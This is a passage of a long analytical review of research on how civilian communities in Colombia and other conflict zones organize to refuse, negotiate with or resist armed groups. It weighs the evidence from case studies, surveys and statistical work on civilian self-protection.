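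The association can sometimes lie and still be believed. In this example, it could vouch for all 70 innocent people and up to 17 guilty ones before the commander stopped listening. But it can't protect every friend and relative, and when its leaders decline to vouch for someone, their refusal may contribute to his death. He might have time to leave the area, or the commander might accept his promise to stop, but neither is certain.

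Regular investigation could also reduce false accusations, because anyone who invents a charge against a neighbour risks being exposed. An armed group that has agreed to hear from the association before acting at least has time to reconsider.

None of this helps if the armed group doesn't care whether the accusation is true. It may want the person's land or be killing people to frighten others into leaving, as the paramilitaries often were around San José. The procedure works best at preventing killings based on bad information, when the commander wants to avoid that mistake.

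### La India and San Tropel

The Stanford Daily's *Alumnus explores how communities restructure in the face of violence* (2022) reports a Stanford talk in which Kaplan compared La India with San Tropel, another small village in the same part of the country. The same paramilitary group threatened both. In 1998 it executed 12 woodcutters in San Tropel and threw their bodies into the Carare river. Three years later it was preparing to kill 11 residents of La India. The association met with the paramilitaries, and all 11 survived.

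Kaplan thinks the difference lay in how well each village was organized. The character of the armed group is unlikely to explain it, since the same group was responsible in both places. But the group may have had different reasons for targeting the woodcutters and the 11 residents, or received new orders in the three years between. The ATCC had also won an international award by 2001, so killing people under its protection could have attracted more attention than killing woodcutters in a place few outsiders had heard of. The two cases show that conciliation can save a whole group of people from an armed group willing to commit a massacre, but not how often it does.

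The association's own records are more useful for that. *Resistir la guerra. O cómo se protegen a sí mismas las comunidades*, Ponce de León's review of the Spanish edition of Kaplan's book, describes how Kaplan used the minutes of the association's meetings and the notes that its representatives wrote in the margins. The representatives recorded how they made decisions and whether they thought they had succeeded. Notes from the time also avoid some of the memory problems that affect interviews.

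Even so, minutes can make conciliation look more successful than it was, because a killing that came without warning never appears as a failed conciliation. The association can intervene only if an armed group makes a threat before it kills. If groups usually gave warnings when they were undecided and killed without warning when they had made up their minds, the association would handle mainly the cases it had the best chance of winning. To judge its whole effect, one would need to count all the killings in its villages and compare them with killings in similar villages elsewhere.

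### The murders of 1990 and the return of violence

On 26 February 1990, less than three years after the association began, gunmen murdered its president, Josué Vargas, along with other leaders and the journalist Silvia Duzán. Aguilera Peña and colleagues describe the massacre as revenge by defenders of the counterinsurgent order on peasants who had dared to propose an unarmed one. Conciliation could not prevent this, because the association's enemies objected to its very existence.

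A court case showed how close those enemies were to the state. In 1998 a regional court acquitted three policemen and an army intelligence officer of promoting paramilitary groups and of murder. Later that year an appeal court reversed part of the decision, finding that the four men had gone on joint patrols with the paramilitaries and supplied them with transport, information and weapons. But it upheld the murder acquittals, and by 2010 no court had punished anyone for the killings.

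The association survived, and its members kept talking to the armed groups without taking up arms. In October 1990 it received the Right Livelihood Award, often called the alternative Nobel Prize. Hernández Delgado and Roa Mendoza write in *Experiencia de resistencia civil de la Asociación de Trabajadores Campesinos del Carare* that the award recognized a nonviolent resistance that had turned dialogue with every armed group into working agreements. Aguilera Peña and colleagues think the leaders' deaths helped create the legend that held the association together afterwards.

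All forms of violence then declined in the area during the 1990s. The same historians give two causes for the decline. The paramilitaries had become dominant and pushed the FARC's 23rd Front back into the mountains. At the same time, the association was negotiating, denouncing abuses and organizing the departure of people in danger. A group that has beaten its rival has fewer suspected informers to worry about, so killings might have fallen even without the association.

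The paramilitaries killed 12 people in San Tropel in 1998, when they already dominated the region, so their dominance did not by itself keep civilians safe. This is some evidence against crediting them with all of the decline in La India's area, but one such case isn't enough to tell how much of it the association achieved.

Violence rose again when coca spread through the region. Drug traffickers gained influence in the association's area and in the association itself. Armed groups broke their agreements and fought for control. They recruited people, killed selected victims, drove others out and resumed offering to settle disputes. Aguilera Peña and colleagues say the association was meanwhile suffering from divisions, mutual distrust and a lack of leaders.

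Each of these problems would have made the others worse. A family that grows coca has to sell it, often to a buyer with links to an armed group, so it can no longer claim that it deals with neither side. An association that vouches for such a family risks its own credibility. Neighbours who distrust one another are less likely to tell their leaders the truth, which makes accusations harder to investigate. The groups now had drug income to fight over, so a commander could lose more by respecting the agreement than he could have in 1987.

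The association couldn't drive out the traffickers or forbid the crop. It tried to persuade growers that coca was harming them, supported eradication and looked for development projects that could replace the income. It also put more work into settling quarrels between members. By about 2011 its area covered 36 villages. Aguilera Peña and colleagues say this recovery had advances and setbacks, and that members still hoped for a territory free of armed groups.

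### Whether places with more councils have fewer killings

The ATCC is unusual, but juntas exist almost everywhere in Colombia, so Kaplan uses them to measure how well organized civilians are. In a statistical study of every municipality in the country, he found the link between juntas and lower homicide rates that Binningsbø reports.

A junta is a reasonable sign of organization because running one takes practice in working together. Kaplan opens his statistical chapter, *How Civilian Organizations Affect Civil War Violence* (2017), with the village of Saucío, which needed a new school. Residents held a fair to raise money, but local authorities squandered it. The villagers then formed a junta with help from an adviser, who taught them bookkeeping and project management, and they finished the school the following year. The junta then worked on electricity and roads. It also led to a cooperative,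 whose shop gave credit and looked after a shared tractor and sewing machine. The sociologist Orlando Fals Borda, who studied the village in 1959, noticed that peasants had stopped taking off their hats when the farm boss passed.

Skills like these would also help if guerrillas arrived later, but counting juntas doesn't show which ones still worked. Some would have been like Saucío's, and others may have existed mainly on paper. Ponce de León notes that information on juntas is scarce and poor.

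*Preventing Rebel Resurgence after Civil War* confirms that armed groups also captured many juntas. A captured junta is counted the same as an independent one. If captured juntas don't protect anyone, including them lowers the average effect, and independent organization may protect people better than the statistics suggest. But if an armed group captures every junta in a district it firmly controls, killings there may be rare because nobody dares to oppose it. The district would then have many juntas and few homicides, even though its people had no autonomy.

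### What the 25 per cent figure measures

People sometimes describe Kaplan's result as a 25 per cent reduction in killings. The Stanford Daily, citing a slide from his 2022 talk about the book, reports that homicide rates calculated from CINEP's data fell by that much with a high presence of juntas.

The book's statistical study compares municipalities with more and fewer juntas, so the 25 per cent figure probably means that the homicide rate was about a quarter lower where juntas were common. "Fell" is misleading if it suggests that violence dropped by that much after villages set up councils. The newspaper doesn't define a high presence or give a margin of error, so the figure is a rough summary of a difference between places and shouldn't be used to predict what a new council would do.

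The number of lives at stake depends on how violent a place is. If poorly organized municipalities had 40 killings per 100,000 people a year and well organized ones had 30 (both rates are invented), a well organized municipality of 20,000 people would have six killings a year instead of eight. In a village of 500, that difference would be about one death in twenty years. No single village could notice an effect of this size, however much it mattered across the country.

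The figure compares whole municipalities, so it also can't show which villages within them were safer. A municipality may include a town and dozens of rural settlements. If most of its juntas were in quiet villages and most of its murders were in the town, we would learn very little from the average about whether juntas protected their own members.

The study's most important limitation as evidence about noncooperation is that it measures juntas, not refusals. A village council could reduce killings by settling land disputes or getting a road built while the village went on paying taxes to the guerrillas. The statistics support the idea that organized civilians are safer, but not that refusing to help armed groups makes them safer.

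### Whether violence decides where councils survive

Armed groups murder council leaders, and frightened people stop going to meetings. If this happened often enough, violent municipalities would end up with few juntas even if juntas protected nobody.

Kaplan addressed this problem before the book, in his doctoral thesis, *Civilian autonomy in civil war* (Kaplan, 2010). He concludes that well-organized communities suffered less violence, other things being equal, and that differences in organization were not simply the result of earlier patterns of conflict or of armed groups choosing to tolerate some communities.

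La Violencia, the civil war of 1948 to 1958, is the earlier conflict that matters most. It could have damaged trust in some places and left feuds that later armed groups exploited. Those places would then have had few juntas and many killings decades later, both because of the old war. Comparing municipalities with similar histories of La Violencia is therefore more informative than comparing all municipalities. If those with more juntas still have fewer killings, the old war probably doesn't explain the difference.

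The order of events also supports his argument. Colombia gave the juntas their legal basis in 1958, before the FARC existed and long before the paramilitaries spread. Saucío's villagers formed theirs because they wanted a school, and they can't have been reacting to armed groups that had not yet appeared. The timing is good evidence about why juntas began, but not about why some were still working forty years later. The advisers who helped set them up may also have preferred villages that were easy to reach and fairly safe.

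Matching can reduce some of these problems. Researchers compare places that are alike in characteristics such as population, geography and past violence but differ in how well organized they are. Binningsbø reports that Kaplan chose the towns for his detailed case studies this way. Matched places may still differ in something the researcher hasn't measured. For example, an energetic mayor might encourage juntas and also get better policing, and a researcher could then easily credit the juntas with what the police had done.

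Choosing towns by matching also helps reduce survivorship bias. An association that paramilitaries destroyed in its first year may have left no leaders to interview or minutes to read. Famous cases therefore make self-protection look more reliable than it is, and the ATCC is one of the most famous. Kaplan says he designed the thesis partly to avoid relying on well-known communities. The statistics include places where organization failed, and San Tropel lets him compare a success with a disaster.

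Ponce de León sees the basic difficulty as knowing whether there would have been more violence if a community had organized differently. Kaplan addresses this by using many kinds of evidence, including eleven months of fieldwork, five case studies and hundreds of interviews, some with former fighters. He also tried the theory on civilian organizations in the Philippines, Afghanistan and Syria. A conclusion is more believable when kinds of evidence with different weaknesses all support it. The size of the effect is harder to determine, because several of the biases could make it look larger than it is.

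### Whether the violence moves next door

A community might also protect itself by making armed groups go elsewhere, in which case the total number of killings might not fall.

Suppose two neighbouring municipalities of equal size would each have had 20 killings. One organizes, and three of its killings happen in the other instead. The organized municipality then has 17 killings to its neighbour's 23, a rate about 26 per cent lower. That is slightly more than the difference Kaplan reports, but the total number of killings hasn't changed. Researchers who compare organized and unorganized places therefore can't tell whether organizing prevented violence or moved it, unless they also check what happened to the neighbours.

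Protest that keeps armed men out is probably more likely than conciliation to move violence to neighbouring communities. If the ATCC persuades a commander that an accusation is false, he has no particular reason to kill somebody in the next village instead. But if a crowd forces an armed group to leave, the group still needs food, recruits and a place to camp, and it may take them from the neighbours.

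The Carare agreement left people outside its boundary. Aguilera Peña and colleagues found the worst violence in the region in Santa Rosa, La Corcovada and San Fernando, and the paramilitaries had named La Corcovada as the edge of the association's area. But much of that violence may have come before the boundary, so it doesn't show that the agreement pushed killers there. The association did at least try to help people beyond those it had first protected. In 2004 it spent its savings on five hectares of shared land in Santa Rosa for 62 poor families. They lived where violence had driven out the old settlers and large estates had replaced them.

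### Self-protection after the FARC

Most of Kaplan's evidence comes from a war in which the FARC and the paramilitaries were the main threats. After the FARC left El Bagre in 2016, several other armed groups began fighting over it, and the army was only sometimes present. Kaplan visited in March 2017 with a delegation from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The juntas were weaker than in many other parts of Colombia, but a regional human rights and peace organization, AHERAMIGUA, worked with the villages.

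People there used much the same methods as before. According to Peace Science Digest, they ran warning networks, discouraged contact with fighters, and protested or talked to armed groups about their conduct. They also had procedures for investigating people accused of collaboration, so that they could vouch for those they found innocent. Such investigations had been the ATCC's most important method, and they were still in use in another region, against a newer mix of armed groups.

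The ICRC could help these communities reach commanders who would not otherwise have listened, and it gave people somewhere safe to meet. Residents said armed men stayed away when its staff were around. But it didn't take up threats against individuals, because it lacked the resources and local knowledge to work out the reasons for each one. It could only help the threatened person leave. If an accused person wanted to stay, the community usually had to argue their case itself.

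Kaplan found that this outside help worked mainly for communities that were already well organized. The ICRC looked for such communities because its work depended on people being able to act together. Communities with the weakest councils needed help more but were less able to use it. Kaplan also saw a risk that the ICRC's presence could make people braver than was safe, since its staff would eventually leave.

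The El Bagre research shows which methods people were using and that the ICRC made them feel safer, but it doesn't measure how many killings were prevented. Kaplan also did his interviews while travelling with the ICRC, which may have made people more willing to praise it.

The ComunPaz programme improved local dispute settlement and reduced people's reliance on armed groups, and its trial has a stronger design. *Preventing Rebel Resurgence after Civil War* covered 149 communities, 72 of which the researchers chose at random to receive the programme, so the difference can't be explained by safer or better organized villages volunteering. The programme trained juntas to keep the peace locally alongside police commanders, who dealt with serious crimes, and civilian police inspectors, who handled smaller conflicts.

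This is the best evidence that at least one of Kaplan's strategies still works after the FARC, although relying less on armed groups does not necessarily mean fewer deaths. The armed groups near these communities also had not yet consolidated control. Where one group already rules, as the Clan del Golfo does around much of San José, a junta that took over settling disputes would challenge the group's authority, and the group might kill the junta's leaders in response.

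## When armed groups tolerate refusal and when they crush it

In 2004 the FARC handed the kidnapped mayor of Toribío back to 400 unarmed guards from Cauca. The following February, soldiers and paramilitaries murdered eight people in San José de Apartadó, three of them children. Both communities were well organized and refused to cooperate with any armed group, so organization alone can't explain why they were treated differently. Armed groups also vary in how long they expect to stay, what they need from a village and how much they care who sees them attack it.

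### How long the group expects to stay

An armed group that expects to hold a village for years gains from keeping people at work and its rules predictable, while one that may lose the village next month gains more from taking what it can now. Arjona thinks armed groups usually plan for the long term, but stop doing so when a rival challenges them or their own fighters won't obey, and sometimes during peace negotiations. She calls the result disorder. Civilians and fighters no longer have a settled understanding of what each may do, and people live with great uncertainty.

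Suppose a village's food, taxes and lack of resistance are worth 10 units a year to an armed group. The group could instead take everything at once, worth 40 units, and get nothing afterwards. If the commander has a chance *q* of keeping the area from each year to the next, the village's cooperation has a total expected value to him of 10/(1 − *q*). With a 90 per cent chance, that is 100 units, and he does better to leave the village alone. If a rival arrives and the chance drops to 50 per cent, the same cooperation is worth only 20 units, so he does better to plunder the village even though it has done nothing differently.

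Patient groups still have reason to crush refusal. A commander who expects to stay for ten years would get ten years of full rule from breaking a village's resistance, so he has more reason to make the effort. Arjona therefore expects patient groups to aim for rebelocracy and to settle for less only where people could resist together. A village can at least bargain with such a group, because both sides expect to keep dealing with each other.

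Masullo found in Colombia that people are most likely to refuse every side when several groups are fighting over their village. *Civilian protective agency* (Krause, Masullo and Paddon Rhoads, 2023), a review of research from many wars, also reports that resistance is more likely where control is contested. This is bad for noncooperation, because commanders in contested places have the shortest time horizons. San José declared itself neutral in the worst year on record for its municipality. The Carare association reached its agreement while control was still contested, but the agreement broke down when coca brought new competition.

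### What the group needs and where it gets its money

An armed group funded by drugs, minerals or a foreign sponsor needs less from the people around it. Arjona discusses the political scientist Jeremy Weinstein's version of this idea, in which groups of committed believers restrain their violence and win support, while predatory groups attract greedy recruits and exploit civilians. She thinks it leaves too much out, because the same group often treats neighbouring villages differently. The FARC had the same finances in Librea as in Zama, two kilometres away, but governed only one of them broadly.

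The FARC earned a great deal from drugs and still made concessions to civilians in many places. Money can buy food and weapons, but it's much harder to buy the silence of every household along a mountain path. Even a rich group therefore needs some cooperation from civilians, though it may decide that fear is an easier way to get it than concessions.

An armed group can also be less willing to leave a village alone when its income comes from the land itself. The paramilitaries around San José, for example, wanted the farmland but not the people living on it. A smuggling route or a mountain pass can have the same effect. *Rebel Territorial Control, Governance, and Political Accountability in Civil War* (Rubin 2018) describes rebels as expanding until the next village would take more resources to hold than it would bring in. Villagers can make their village harder to hold by refusing to cooperate,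 but they can do little about its value to an armed group, which can depend on things like the price of cocaine.

Krause and colleagues add discipline and political education to the list of armed groups' traits that leave civilians room to act. A commander's promise is of little use if the fighters at a roadblock haven't heard of it or won't obey it. But discipline makes fighters do what their leaders want, so it protects a village only when those leaders want restraint.

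### Why fighters complied in three peace territories

Most research on peace communities relies on what civilians say. Mouly, Hernández Delgado and Garrido (2019) interviewed combatants as well as civilians between 2002 and 2018 to learn how the armed groups saw things. They studied three Colombian territories that had asked armed groups to respect their autonomy: Samaniego, Las Mercedes and the area of the Carare association. The three territories faced different armed groups at different stages of the war, and their success varied.

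According to Peace Science Digest's summary of the study, the groups responded mainly to political, security and moral considerations. Politically, guerrillas who claim to fight for the people look bad when a large crowd demands that they stop hurting civilians. The moral considerations included wanting to live up to their own principles and to avoid harming relatives, friends or neighbours. Economic dependence on civilians also mattered, but often less.

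Armed groups had a security reason to listen when people in these territories threatened to leave together. Fighters hide among civilians partly because the law protects civilians from attack, and an empty village gives them no cover. The same threat would have been useless in San José, where the paramilitaries had ordered people to leave.

The researchers also found that armed groups were more willing to comply where the community was impartial and gave no help to anyone. This directly supports noncooperation, because it means some commanders did treat refusal as a guarantee that the village would not help their enemies. Ongoing peace talks could also help. This is consistent with Arjona, who says only that certain negotiations shorten a group's time horizon. A group that hopes to gain from talks has a reason to behave, while one that expects to disband in six months may not.

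Former fighters' accounts of their own motives are useful but hardly neutral. A man who spared a village because he feared bad press may prefer to remember that he respected its people. The study is therefore better evidence that these considerations mattered than of which mattered most.

### Holding a group to its own words

One method the researchers describe is the rhetorical trap, a term from Kaplan's work. A villager gets a commander to agree with a principle his group already claims to hold, then points to an act that contradicts it. A farmer might ask a guerrilla officer whether his movement defends the poor, and then why his men took a poor widow's only mule. The officer can return the mule, or explain in front of his own men why the principle doesn't apply to her.

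The trap can work on a sincere commander because he is ashamed, and on a cynical one because other people are listening. It takes little effort, and it lets the commander give way while claiming to follow his own rules. It suits small requests best, since no guerrilla army would give up a province because its conduct there contradicted its stated principles.

Appealing to an armed group's ideals works only if the group has stated some. The FARC, the ELN and the Colombian state had all committed to respect international humanitarian law. The paramilitaries had not, but they claimed to protect people from the guerrillas, so villagers could appeal to that claim. A group can still evade such an appeal by denying that its victims deserve protection, as the paramilitary commanders did when they said that the children murdered near San José would have grown up to be guerrillas.

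### Outside witnesses and humanitarian zones

Accompaniment means outside observers stay with a threatened community or visit it regularly. They are unarmed and can't stop an attack, but they make it more likely that embassies, courts and newspapers will hear about it, so an attacker who cares how any of them react has more to lose.

The Inter-Church Commission for Justice and Peace, whose founder Javier Giraldo advised San José, has done this work since 1988. Avvenire reports that it also helped displaced communities create humanitarian zones, which civilians set apart from the fighting and bar armed people from entering. The emblematic cases it has pursued include Operation Genesis, an army and paramilitary offensive in February 1997 that displaced 3,500 people, most of them Afro-Colombian. A humanitarian zone lets people like them live together near their land, within a marked boundary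 that a soldier can't claim to have crossed by accident.

There is reasonable evidence that armed groups behave differently when outsiders are watching. Mouly and colleagues list outside attention among the things that led groups to comply, and residents of El Bagre told Kaplan that armed men stayed away while Red Cross staff were around. It is much less clear how many attacks this prevents, and San José's heavy losses despite its outside allies don't settle it. Comparing communities with and without observers would mislead, because observers go where the threats are worst. Accompanied communities could easily suffer more violence than others even if accompaniment worked well.

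Comparing equally threatened communities with and without observers, or the same community in weeks with and without them, would give better evidence. Even then, fewer attacks during visits might only mean that the gunmen waited for the observers to leave. Testimony and the survival of particular settlements are not enough to separate the effect of a humanitarian zone's boundary from that of the commission's lawyers and visitors.

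United Nations peacekeepers also have trouble giving this kind of help. Krause and colleagues report that peacekeepers talk to communities about protection much more than they used to, but rarely support what the communities themselves are doing. Because peacekeepers carry weapons and some armed groups regard them as partisan, the people they visit may look as if they have chosen a side.

### Why close-knit villages attracted guerrillas in the Philippines

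Rubin tested a more complicated version of the idea that guerrillas avoid organized villages because those villages are hard to rule. He studied the New People's Army, the communist guerrilla force in the Philippines. He used a government household census to measure how far kinship ties connected the different families in each village, assuming that people in well-connected villages can act together more easily. For guerrilla control, he used the Philippine army's yearly intelligence assessments from 2011 to 2014. His main sample covers 12,472 villages in 569 poor municipalities.

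On average, the guerrillas were *more* likely to control close-knit villages. A village one standard deviation better connected than another had about 15 per cent higher odds of being under at least some guerrilla influence (margin of error 6 to 25 per cent). Only 2.3 per cent of the yearly records showed such influence, so one standard deviation would raise a typical village's risk to about 2.6 per cent. But some villages were more than ten standard deviations above the average, and for them the difference could be large.

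Rubin (2019), in *Rebel Territorial Control and Civilian Collective Action in Civil War*, argues that a village that can act together is both a better partner for rebels and a tougher opponent. It can supply more food and keep everyone quiet when soldiers come, but it can also demand protection and services in return, and resist if the rebels don't provide them. Rubin argues that the outcome depends on how well the state already serves the village. Where the state neglects people, even minimal rebel government is an improvement, so they ask for little and the guerrillas gain their cooperation easily. Where the state already provides decent services, people ask for so much that the guerrillas stay away.

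The results fit the first half of this argument well. The link between close families and guerrilla control was strongest where local government was worst, and it weakened as government improved. Rubin expects the link to turn negative eventually, but its weakening does not show that organized villages kept guerrillas out. He also used interviews in 75 randomly chosen villages in eastern Mindanao to check whether people dealt with the guerrillas as his theory describes.

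The army's assessments may distort the result. A close-knit village that refuses to tell soldiers anything can look to an intelligence officer like a guerrilla village, even if it tells the guerrillas nothing either. Some of the communities in Rubin's data could therefore have been neutral. Still, his result matters for Arjona's theory because it suggests that rebels don't just pick weak villages, but may also seek out strong ones where the state has left people with no better partner.

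Sagada, an indigenous community in the northern Philippines, instead used its organization to declare itself a peace zone in 1989 and ban both the army and the New People's Army. In *The Community-led Peace Zone of Indigenous Peoples in Sagada, Philippines*, Macaspac (2018) concludes that the zone effectively kept both out for almost 30 years and prevented civilian deaths and displacement from the conflict. Sagada shows that a declared refusal can last outside Colombia. But it is a well-known success that people already held up as a model for other countries, while Rubin's villages include thousands of little-known ones.

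### Rebels who let people govern themselves

Arjona and Kaplan treat local autonomy as something civilians win from armed groups, but Breslawski (2021), in *The Social Terrain of Rebel Held Territory*, argues that rebels often grant it willingly. Governing is expensive, and a poor rebel group may be glad to leave it to somebody else. In Uganda, the National Resistance Army introduced village elections although the population had never experienced elections and had not demanded them. Rebels in the Congo invited former civil servants back to their posts to make their own work simpler.

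Breslawski expects the way rebels treat civilians to depend on whether the rebels claim to be fighting for them and on how cohesive the community is. Rebels who don't make that claim are likely to control civilians by violence alone. Those who do can leave local affairs to a cohesive community, but they run a divided one through their own people. She tests this on a cross-national dataset and on interviews with village heads, residents and former fighters in Aceh, an Indonesian province that had a separatist war.

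Arjona and Breslawski would both expect a well-organized village under rebel control to keep running its own affairs, Arjona because the rebels fear resistance and Breslawski because leaving the village alone saves them trouble. One way to tell which explanation fits is to look at what happens when the group wants to take over. In Zama and Caño Mochuelo, the FARC tried to govern more broadly and retreated when people objected, which supports Arjona. Where the group never tried, the village's autonomy may last only as long as it is convenient for the group.

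### Local leaders in Côte d'Ivoire

By 2003 a rebel movement called the Forces Nouvelles controlled about 60 per cent of Côte d'Ivoire. In *Local elites, civil resistance, and the responsiveness of rebel governance* (2021), van Baalen asked why the rebels listened to civilians more in some places than in others. According to Ratner's *The Limits of Non-Violence*, van Baalen compared four areas using local newspaper archives and 93 interviews with people who had taken part in rebel government or in civilian responses to it.

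The rebels were unusually accommodating in Odienné, a northern town where a few landowning families controlled the cashew trade. Most people who grew or traded cashews depended on those families, who could bring a large crowd into the streets at a day's notice. A newspaper called the town the most troublesome in rebel territory. The rebels set up a civilian council that could veto their decisions, and they negotiated taxes with the traders. Their leaders told van Baalen that they had dismissed several commanders whose manner they feared would start an uprising.

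In the southern neighbourhoods of Man, local leaders had kept their followers by handing out government money. When the rebels took the city, the money stopped and the leaders lost their influence. In a 2008 survey, nearly 50 per cent more people there reported violence under the rebels than in the north of the city, where local leaders had kept stronger networks.

These leaders were not necessarily popular or fair. Trust in local institutions is central to Arjona's theory, but a cashew trader may join a protest because he depends on the family that buys his crop and doesn't want to annoy them. The rebels had the same reason to be careful whether people protested out of trust or dependence. It is harder to tell what the traders themselves would have preferred.

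Strong leaders could also help the rebels. Van Baalen's dissertation, *Guns and Governance*, which adds a statistical analysis of 162 rebel-held areas, concludes that strong local elites made rebels more responsive because they could mobilize people either to cooperate or to resist. A leader who could only start riots would be a nuisance to a commander, but one who could also supply taxes and public order could offer them in return for concessions. According to MIT GovLab, rebel rule across the country often depended on such people, including village chiefs and schoolteachers.

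Organization alone did not make the rebels responsive where they had no political ties to the population. The Forces Nouvelles drew most of their support from northern ethnic groups, and in the places van Baalen studied they became responsive only where they had a substantial ethnic constituency. With four areas to compare, it is hard to separate the effect of ethnicity from that of strong leaders. But the finding is consistent with Breslawski's expectation that rebels treat people differently when they don't claim to represent them.

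### When leaders bring a whole community over to an armed group

Armed groups want a local leader who can speak for a whole village and be obeyed. Rubin recounts that the Taliban recovered in southern and eastern Afghanistan partly through alliances with tribal leaders. The Taliban promised protection and courts in some places and punished people who refused to collaborate in others. Many communities that had sided with NATO in 2001 and 2002 came to actively support the insurgency. Where communities resisted at first, the Taliban often used violence to subdue them.

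Something similar happened on the other side in Iraq, where Sunni tribal leaders in Anbar province turned against al-Qaeda and supported the Iraqi government and American forces, despite their hostility to both. Their help contributed to the successes against al-Qaeda in 2007 and was important in nearly ending its territorial control in the Sunni provinces. This may have been an improvement for residents, but it was not neutrality, because the leaders used their networks to bring in one armed group when they could have used them to keep every group out.

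Any community that acts together because people follow their leaders has this weakness. An armed group has to win over or frighten households one at a time in a village where each decides for itself, but in a tightly led village it may need only a single agreement with the leaders. San José's yearly council elections and its requirement that each member personally accept the rules probably made such a deal harder, since a leader couldn't deliver the members' cooperation without their noticing.

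Seeking protection can also strengthen armed groups. Krause and colleagues cite Verweijen's research in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where civilians' search for immediate protection gave armed groups a larger role in everyday social life and led rival protectors to compete violently.

### Communities that stayed out of communal violence

Jana Krause has studied a different kind of conflict, in the Nigerian city of Jos and in Ambon, in Indonesia's Maluku province, where Christian and Muslim communities fought each other. Courtright (2020) reports her view that the fighting had its roots in local politics and economics. Armed groups there wanted residents to join in against their neighbours. Residents could refuse by not fighting and not letting fighters use the neighbourhood, which is only part of what a peace community in Colombia refuses.

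Dadin Kowa, a mixed neighbourhood of Jos, stayed out of major violence in 2001, 2008 and 2010. Krause's *Non-Violence and Civilian Agency in Communal War* (2017) compares it with an almost adjoining neighbourhood that had a similar ethnic, religious and economic make-up but was violent. According to Peace Science Digest's summary, Krause argues that residents' efforts to prevent violence, including what men and women expected of each other about fighting, explain much of the difference. As with Arjona's comparison in Viotá, the two places may still differ in something nobody recorded.

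Krause did more than 200 interviews in the two countries for *Resilient Communities* (2018), including some with former fighters. She found residents evading armed groups, supporting them and collectively resisting them within the same conflicts. So religious identity alone didn't determine what people did, even when the fighting was supposedly about religion.

*Opting Out of War* (Anderson and Wallace, 2013) describes thirteen communities around the world that stayed out of the wars around them, including Jaghori district in Afghanistan, the Bosnian city of Tuzla and the Muslim community in Rwanda. Their reasons were more practical than ideological, and most did not try to influence the wider war.

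Anderson and Wallace identify six things the thirteen had in common. They decided as a community to stay out and chose a familiar identity that was incompatible with the war. They kept services and trade going, settled their own disputes under agreed codes of conduct, and celebrated festivals and sporting events together. They protected themselves by dealing directly with fighters and sometimes tricking them. Such an identity helps explain how Rwanda's Muslims could form a nonwar community in a conflict that divided people into Hutu and Tutsi, since their religion gave them another way to identify themselves.

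All thirteen communities succeeded, so the list can't show which of the six capacities mattered. An armed group might have destroyed another village that had all six. The cases are good evidence that people in very different societies can opt out, and that they can do it with the leaders and organizations they already have.

### Refusal under the Islamic State and other jihadist groups

Few armed groups have punished disobedience as harshly as the Islamic State, which governed the Iraqi city of Mosul from 2014 to 2017. It belonged to a wave of jihadist groups that tried to run their own states. The working paper *Confronting the Caliphate* (2019) notes that such groups created more proto-states between 2011 and 2016 than in the previous twenty years. They too depended on civilians to pay taxes, teach in schools and collect rubbish.

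In 2018 Svensson, Hall and colleagues surveyed 1,022 people who lived in Mosul when the Islamic State took over (*How ordinary Iraqis resisted the Islamic State*).

| Kind of resistance | Examples | Share who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday resistance | Smoking, shaving, skipping prayers, working slowly | 83% |
| Withdrawing cooperation | Not paying taxes, avoiding the group's courts, leaving school | 62% |
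| Open resistance | Slogans, occupying public spaces, confronting members | 22% |
| Public demonstrations (part of open resistance) | | 6% |

The more visible the act, the fewer people reported it, as one would expect where the authorities whipped people for alleged tax evasion. Most of these acts were individual. A man who hid his income from a tax collector withheld something the group wanted, but he hadn't joined an organized refusal, and his neighbours may not have known.

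The figures are probably too high, because by 2018 the Islamic State had lost and the Iraqi government was treating its suspected supporters severely, so people had good reason to claim that they had resisted. Svensson and colleagues reply that respondents filled in the survey privately and reported seeing others resist at roughly similar rates. The vast majority also said that the group had improved government in Mosul in some ways, which would be an odd thing to say if they were trying to look like opponents. This also means that many people resisted a ruler whose services they partly approved of. Svensson and Smart, whose work Krause and colleagues summarize, suggest that people may have done so because they didn't identify with the group.

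Open protest was more common in Syria. Svensson and four co-authors counted more than 600 village-level protests in areas under jihadist control between 2014 and 2018, according to *Confronting the caliphate*, a Danish Institute for International Studies article about their book. The group Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham, which controlled much of Idlib province, ordered motorcycle passengers to sit sideways so that men wouldn't hold each other. Men mocked the rule by riding past checkpoints in exaggerated embraces, and the group dropped it. In the town of Kafr Takharim, the group taxed the olive oil harvest and at first repressed the protests, but it gave in after several neighbouring towns protested in support.

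Specific demands were generally more likely to succeed. An armed group gives up much less by lifting a roadblock than by leaving a town. But protesters in one Idlib town spent months demanding that a group leave, until it did. Dino Krause, who co-wrote the book, accepts that the effects of protest are hard to separate from those of the fighting, so a group that retreats after a protest may have done so because of the fighting.

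People resisted differently elsewhere. When jihadists took Timbuktu and other towns in northern Mali in 2012, residents blocked a square to stop an amputation and took their children out of segregated schools. Mali had strong women's associations and a tradition of open debate. In the Sunni areas of Iraq, where tribes had weapons and militias, resistance between 2006 and 2008 was mainly armed. In al-Mukalla, a Yemeni city under jihadist rule in 2015 and 2016, people organized neither peaceful nor armed resistance. *Confronting the caliphate*, an article comparing the cases, attributes the differences partly to how far each group adapted to local customs and partly to whether people had civic or tribal networks they could use to organize. A group can therefore avoid resistance by demanding less, as Arjona's armed groups do when they settle for aliocracy.

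### Which findings hold outside Colombia

Some of these findings come from several countries and kinds of armed group, while others depend almost entirely on Colombia.

| Finding | Main evidence | How far it travels |
|---|---|---|
| Existing networks and leaders make collective resistance easier | Colombia, Côte d'Ivoire, Mali | Widely |
| The same networks can deliver cooperation to an armed group | The Philippines, Côte d'Ivoire, Afghanistan, Iraq | Widely |
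| Groups listen more to people they claim to represent | Colombia, Côte d'Ivoire, Aceh | Fairly widely |
| Armed groups concede small, specific demands more readily | Colombia, Syria | Probably widely |
| Contested control encourages organized resistance | Colombia, Mozambique | Fairly widely |
| Trusted institutions from before the war limit armed rule | Arjona's Colombian communities | Tested systematically only in Colombia |
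| More village councils go with fewer killings | Kaplan's Colombian municipalities | Measured only in Colombia |
| Local leaders can clear people accused of informing | The Carare association, El Bagre | Colombia |
| Outside witnesses and humanitarian zones deter attacks | Testimony and particular Colombian cases | Uncertain even in Colombia |

Given the first two findings, we should expect a well-organized community to have more power over armed groups than a divided one, but it may use that power to get good terms for its cooperation. Whether it refuses instead depends on things other than organization, such as a belief that helping any side will get people killed, or a religion that forbids taking part. The Jehovah's Witnesses at Carico in Mozambique had such a religion, while the cashew families of Odienné had a business to run, which gave them a reason to bargain.

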